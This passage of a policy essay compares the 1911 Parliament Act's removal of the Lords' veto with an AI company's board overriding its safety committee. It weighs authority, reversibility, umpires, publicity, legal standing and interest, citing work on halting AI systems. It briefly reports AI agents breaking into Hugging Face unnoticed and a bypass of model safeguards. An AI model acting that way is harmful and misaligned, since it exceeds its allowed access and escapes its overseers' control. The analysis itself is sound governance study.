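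If McLean is right, the standard story ends too early. The Parliament Act removed the Lords' veto over home rule, but people with no formal veto then blocked home rule in Ulster. Some of the resistance came from inside the government. The Treasury's most senior official had written to Lord Rosebery in 1908 that he could not believe the Lords would "swallow the Budget", and the army's director of military operations was advising the Ulster Protestants. Likewise, a board that lawfully replaced its safety committee might still need the cooperation of engineers who agreed with the old committee.

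McLean still wants an upper house to check the Commons, but he wants it elected, with members serving a single long term, perhaps 15 years, because he thinks any body that checks the government must also answer to the people. By that standard neither a company's board nor a trust that chooses its own members is an adequate check.

### Financial interest

Many peers had a personal reason to oppose the budget because they owned land and it taxed land. Lloyd George told his Newcastle audience that 10,000 people owned the soil of Britain and everyone else was a trespasser. The peers' landholdings may be why the land taxes, though small, angered the Lords more than the rest of the budget did. They also feared heavier land taxes later, but for a large landowner that fear was hard to separate from self-interest.

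A safety body is supposed to have no such stake. Anthropic's trustees meet that standard financially. OpenAI's committee is a harder case because most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even the two exceptions, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, help run a charity that becomes richer when the company succeeds.

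Outside evaluators have proposed a stricter test for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers outside specialists who work inside an AI company to assess its risks. It says their organisations should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. An organisation run by OpenAI Group's directors would fail this test, but those directors may sit on the committee that can halt a release.

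Peers who owned land gained by refusing the budget, so the Liberals could dismiss their refusal as selfish. But a director of an AI company generally gains by approving a model. A director's vote to refuse one is therefore more credible, because it goes against the director's own interest, and outsiders should be more suspicious of votes to approve.

### Legal standing

A safety committee may exist only because a board voted to create it, whereas the Lords did not owe their existence to the Commons. Even a safety body backed by charter rights or a public agreement is less secure than the Lords were before 1911.

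*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension. The peers would have passed easily, since nobody could dismiss them and they received no salary. OpenAI's committee would do less well, because the Foundation's board can dismiss the committee's members.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends funding that a company cannot withdraw, and fixed, staggered terms during which members can be removed only for good cause, such as misconduct. It criticises the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees. A trustee who wants another term has to keep the goodwill of the other trustees, though not directly that of the company.

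The precedent probably overstates how hard an override would be, because the peers had a stronger legal position than a safety committee whose membership the board controls. Such a board might do in one meeting what took Asquith more than a year and a half. But the peers lost their veto despite their strong position, so a weaker body has even more reason to take the precedent as a warning.

### Who could act as umpire

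George V's promise to create peers if necessary broke the deadlock between the two houses. McLean describes both him and Edward VII as intervening on the Unionist side, but politicians accepted that only the king could create peers. No AI company has anyone in this position, although several outsiders have some of the necessary powers.

Courts can decide whether directors have broken a charter or a contract. They are less suited to judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, and they can act only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. California's attorney general could sue over the promises OpenAI made about its safety committee in their agreement, but that agreement covers only OpenAI.

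Regulators have little power to stop a model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that Congress has given nobody a specific power to halt an AI system. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced models but expressly does not authorise compulsory approval before release. State laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to report, assess or disclose risks. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but such rules seldom specify who may use it or when. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when it could restart.

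The US government has forced a company to withdraw models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. It objected that the bypass was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

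The government was imposing its own veto here, not settling a dispute inside Anthropic. In another dispute, it might side with a company against the company's own safety body. According to Austin, President Trump threatened AI companies in September with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is investigating several of these companies for possible harm to consumers. He also belongs to a task force that manages the government's relations with them. An FTC official has said the United States needs to "win this SI race", where SI means superintelligence. A safety body that appealed to the government could not predict which side the government would take.

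OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that FINRA works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that no such agency oversees the new authority.

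Embedded evaluators would see the evidence for themselves, so they might seem better placed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. OpenAI announced its first such programme in November, with staff from four organisations. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

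Even with full access, evaluators could only look and warn. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast them with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. As a last step, a supervisor can freeze a product or stop a bank from paying dividends. But this power is useful only if the supervisor is willing to use it. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but still had not taken its strongest measure when the bank collapsed in 2023.

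An AI company in deadlock has no outsider whose decision both sides accept as final. Whoever controls appointments would have a large advantage, and the losing side would have to hope for help from staff, a court or the government.

### Reversibility

Parliament repealed the land duties in 1920, a decade after the Lords had let them through. Lloyd George was prime minister by then, but his coalition depended on Conservative votes. McLean and Nou consider incompetence, impracticability and vetoes as explanations for the duties' failure. They prefer vetoes because they think this explains the most with the fewest assumptions. If they are right, the Lords helped to defeat the policy that had angered them most, even though they lost the dispute over the budget.

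Lord Curzon had warned that the machinery for valuing land would be hard to dismantle, and he was partly right. The Valuation Office, which the government set up in 1910 to do the work, outlived the land duties and valued property for other taxes. But landowners no longer had to pay the duties, so Parliament could largely correct the decision if it had been a mistake.

A company that publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot reverse the decision, because it cannot recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that there is then no single company in which to place a supervisor. They argue that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if someone can intervene beforehand. A safety body that lost a vote over publishing weights could not hope, as the Unionists could, that a later majority would undo the decision.

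Most leading American models run on computers their developers control, so the developers can withdraw access. Anthropic withdrew access to Fable 5 and restored it worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass. An override that released a hosted model by mistake would therefore be easier to correct than the land duties were.

Withdrawing a model does not undo what people or AI agents have already done with it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Withdrawal also requires someone to notice the harm and act. Perez used two language models to classify reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis, the models found no sign that anyone had stopped the system. Reported incidents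 are not a random sample, and many involved much simpler systems than Fable 5. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume a company will withdraw a model just because it can.

Political decisions can have permanent effects too. Parliament could suspend home rule but could not easily disarm the men who had organised against it. The difference is therefore one of degree, but a large one when a company publishes weights or releases a model that could help someone build a weapon.

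In 1909 there was a good case for letting the Commons prevail and correcting any mistake afterwards. That case is weaker for releasing an AI model, because a mistaken release may do harm that nobody can repair. A company that mistakenly withholds a model loses money and perhaps its lead over rivals, but it can still release the model next month. This difference favours the side that wants to wait, unless waiting would let a more reckless developer take the lead.

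### Publicity and Meta's Oversight Board

The peers debated the budget in public for six days, so voters could read their reasons, as historians still can, whereas AI safety reviews are mostly confidential. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that OpenAI's safety committee does not publish its decisions, and that the company added mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, even with the committee in place. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee opposed the features, approved them or never considered them.

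A board risks little by overriding a safety veto that outsiders never learn about, because they will see only an ordinary release. In 1909, by contrast, both sides had to persuade the public, which prolonged the crisis and probably made the result easier to accept.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helps hackers could help other hackers, whereas a debate about land taxes endangered nobody. Parts of the crisis were also secret, since the party leaders negotiated in private and the king's promise was not revealed for months. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a compromise in which a supervisor would see the full record of each decision, and the public would learn who made it, whether anyone had challenged it and what happened afterwards.

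Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets outsiders overrule it in public through its Oversight Board, launched in 2019 to review the company's decisions about which posts to leave up or take down. Suzanne Nossel, a board member, draws on that experience in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. Yoshino and Lemos, also members, write that the board has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta on the posts in question, and more than 300 recommendations, which do not. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

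Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should have independent bodies that publish their decisions and reasons in the same way. In July 2026 they complained that Anthropic's trust worked in "near-total opacity". The trust agreement has since become public, but it only lists the trustees' powers and doesn't show how they use them. Yoshino and Lemos also cite Nossel's criticism that Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out principles for Claude, has no means of enforcement.

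The board's record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a ruling that delayed its main product, because restoring or removing one post has little effect on Meta's business. The board's power to bind Meta also lasts only as long as it has the money to make decisions. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, which summarises reporting by Engadget, describes dwindling investment and doubts about the board's role. The board also wanted to work for other companies, but Meta had so far declined to allow it. A company can therefore weaken an oversight body without defying any of its decisions, by cutting its funding and keeping it from finding other clients.

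### How much each difference weakens the precedent

The table ranks the differences, starting with the most damaging. The order is a judgment about a developer that hosts its own models.

| Difference | How it weakens the precedent | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority | A board lacks the public mandate that justified the override in 1911. | Very little. Safety bodies are unelected too, but that gives the board no mandate. |
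| 2. Reversibility | Nobody may be able to correct a mistaken override. | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, though not the harm it has done. |
| 3. Umpire | Nobody has the king's accepted power to end a deadlock. | Courts and governments have parts of that power. |
| 4. Publicity | An override may happen without outsiders knowing there was a refusal. | A company can publish its decisions, and staff may reveal them. |
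| 5. Legal standing | A board may need far less time and help than Asquith did. | Charter rights and public agreements protect some bodies. |
| 6. Interest | Safety bodies are meant to lack the peers' financial motive. | Overlapping boards bring a financial motive back, though it favours approval. |

The difference in authority matters most because the main reason for thinking that the right side won in 1911 does not apply to an AI developer. Even if everything else matches, the comparison gives no grounds for saying that a board ought to prevail over its safety body. Reversibility also affects whether the board ought to prevail, but its importance varies from one release to another.

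The lack of an umpire matters more for predicting what would happen, because a company dispute is unlikely to follow the same course without someone in the king's position to settle it. The difference in publicity is less important because a company could change how publicly it handles disputes without changing its charter.

Legal standing ranks low because a weaker legal position makes a veto easier to override, so the difference does little to undermine the warning that a lawful veto can fall. It would rank much higher if the question were only how closely the institutions resemble each other. Self-interest comes last because peers without land also opposed the budget, and because the OpenAI directors most likely to have a conflict of interest have reasons to approve models rather than block them.

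For a developer that publishes its weights, the most important difference would be reversibility. Even a board with a perfect democratic mandate could not recall the model if it later found that its safety body had been right.
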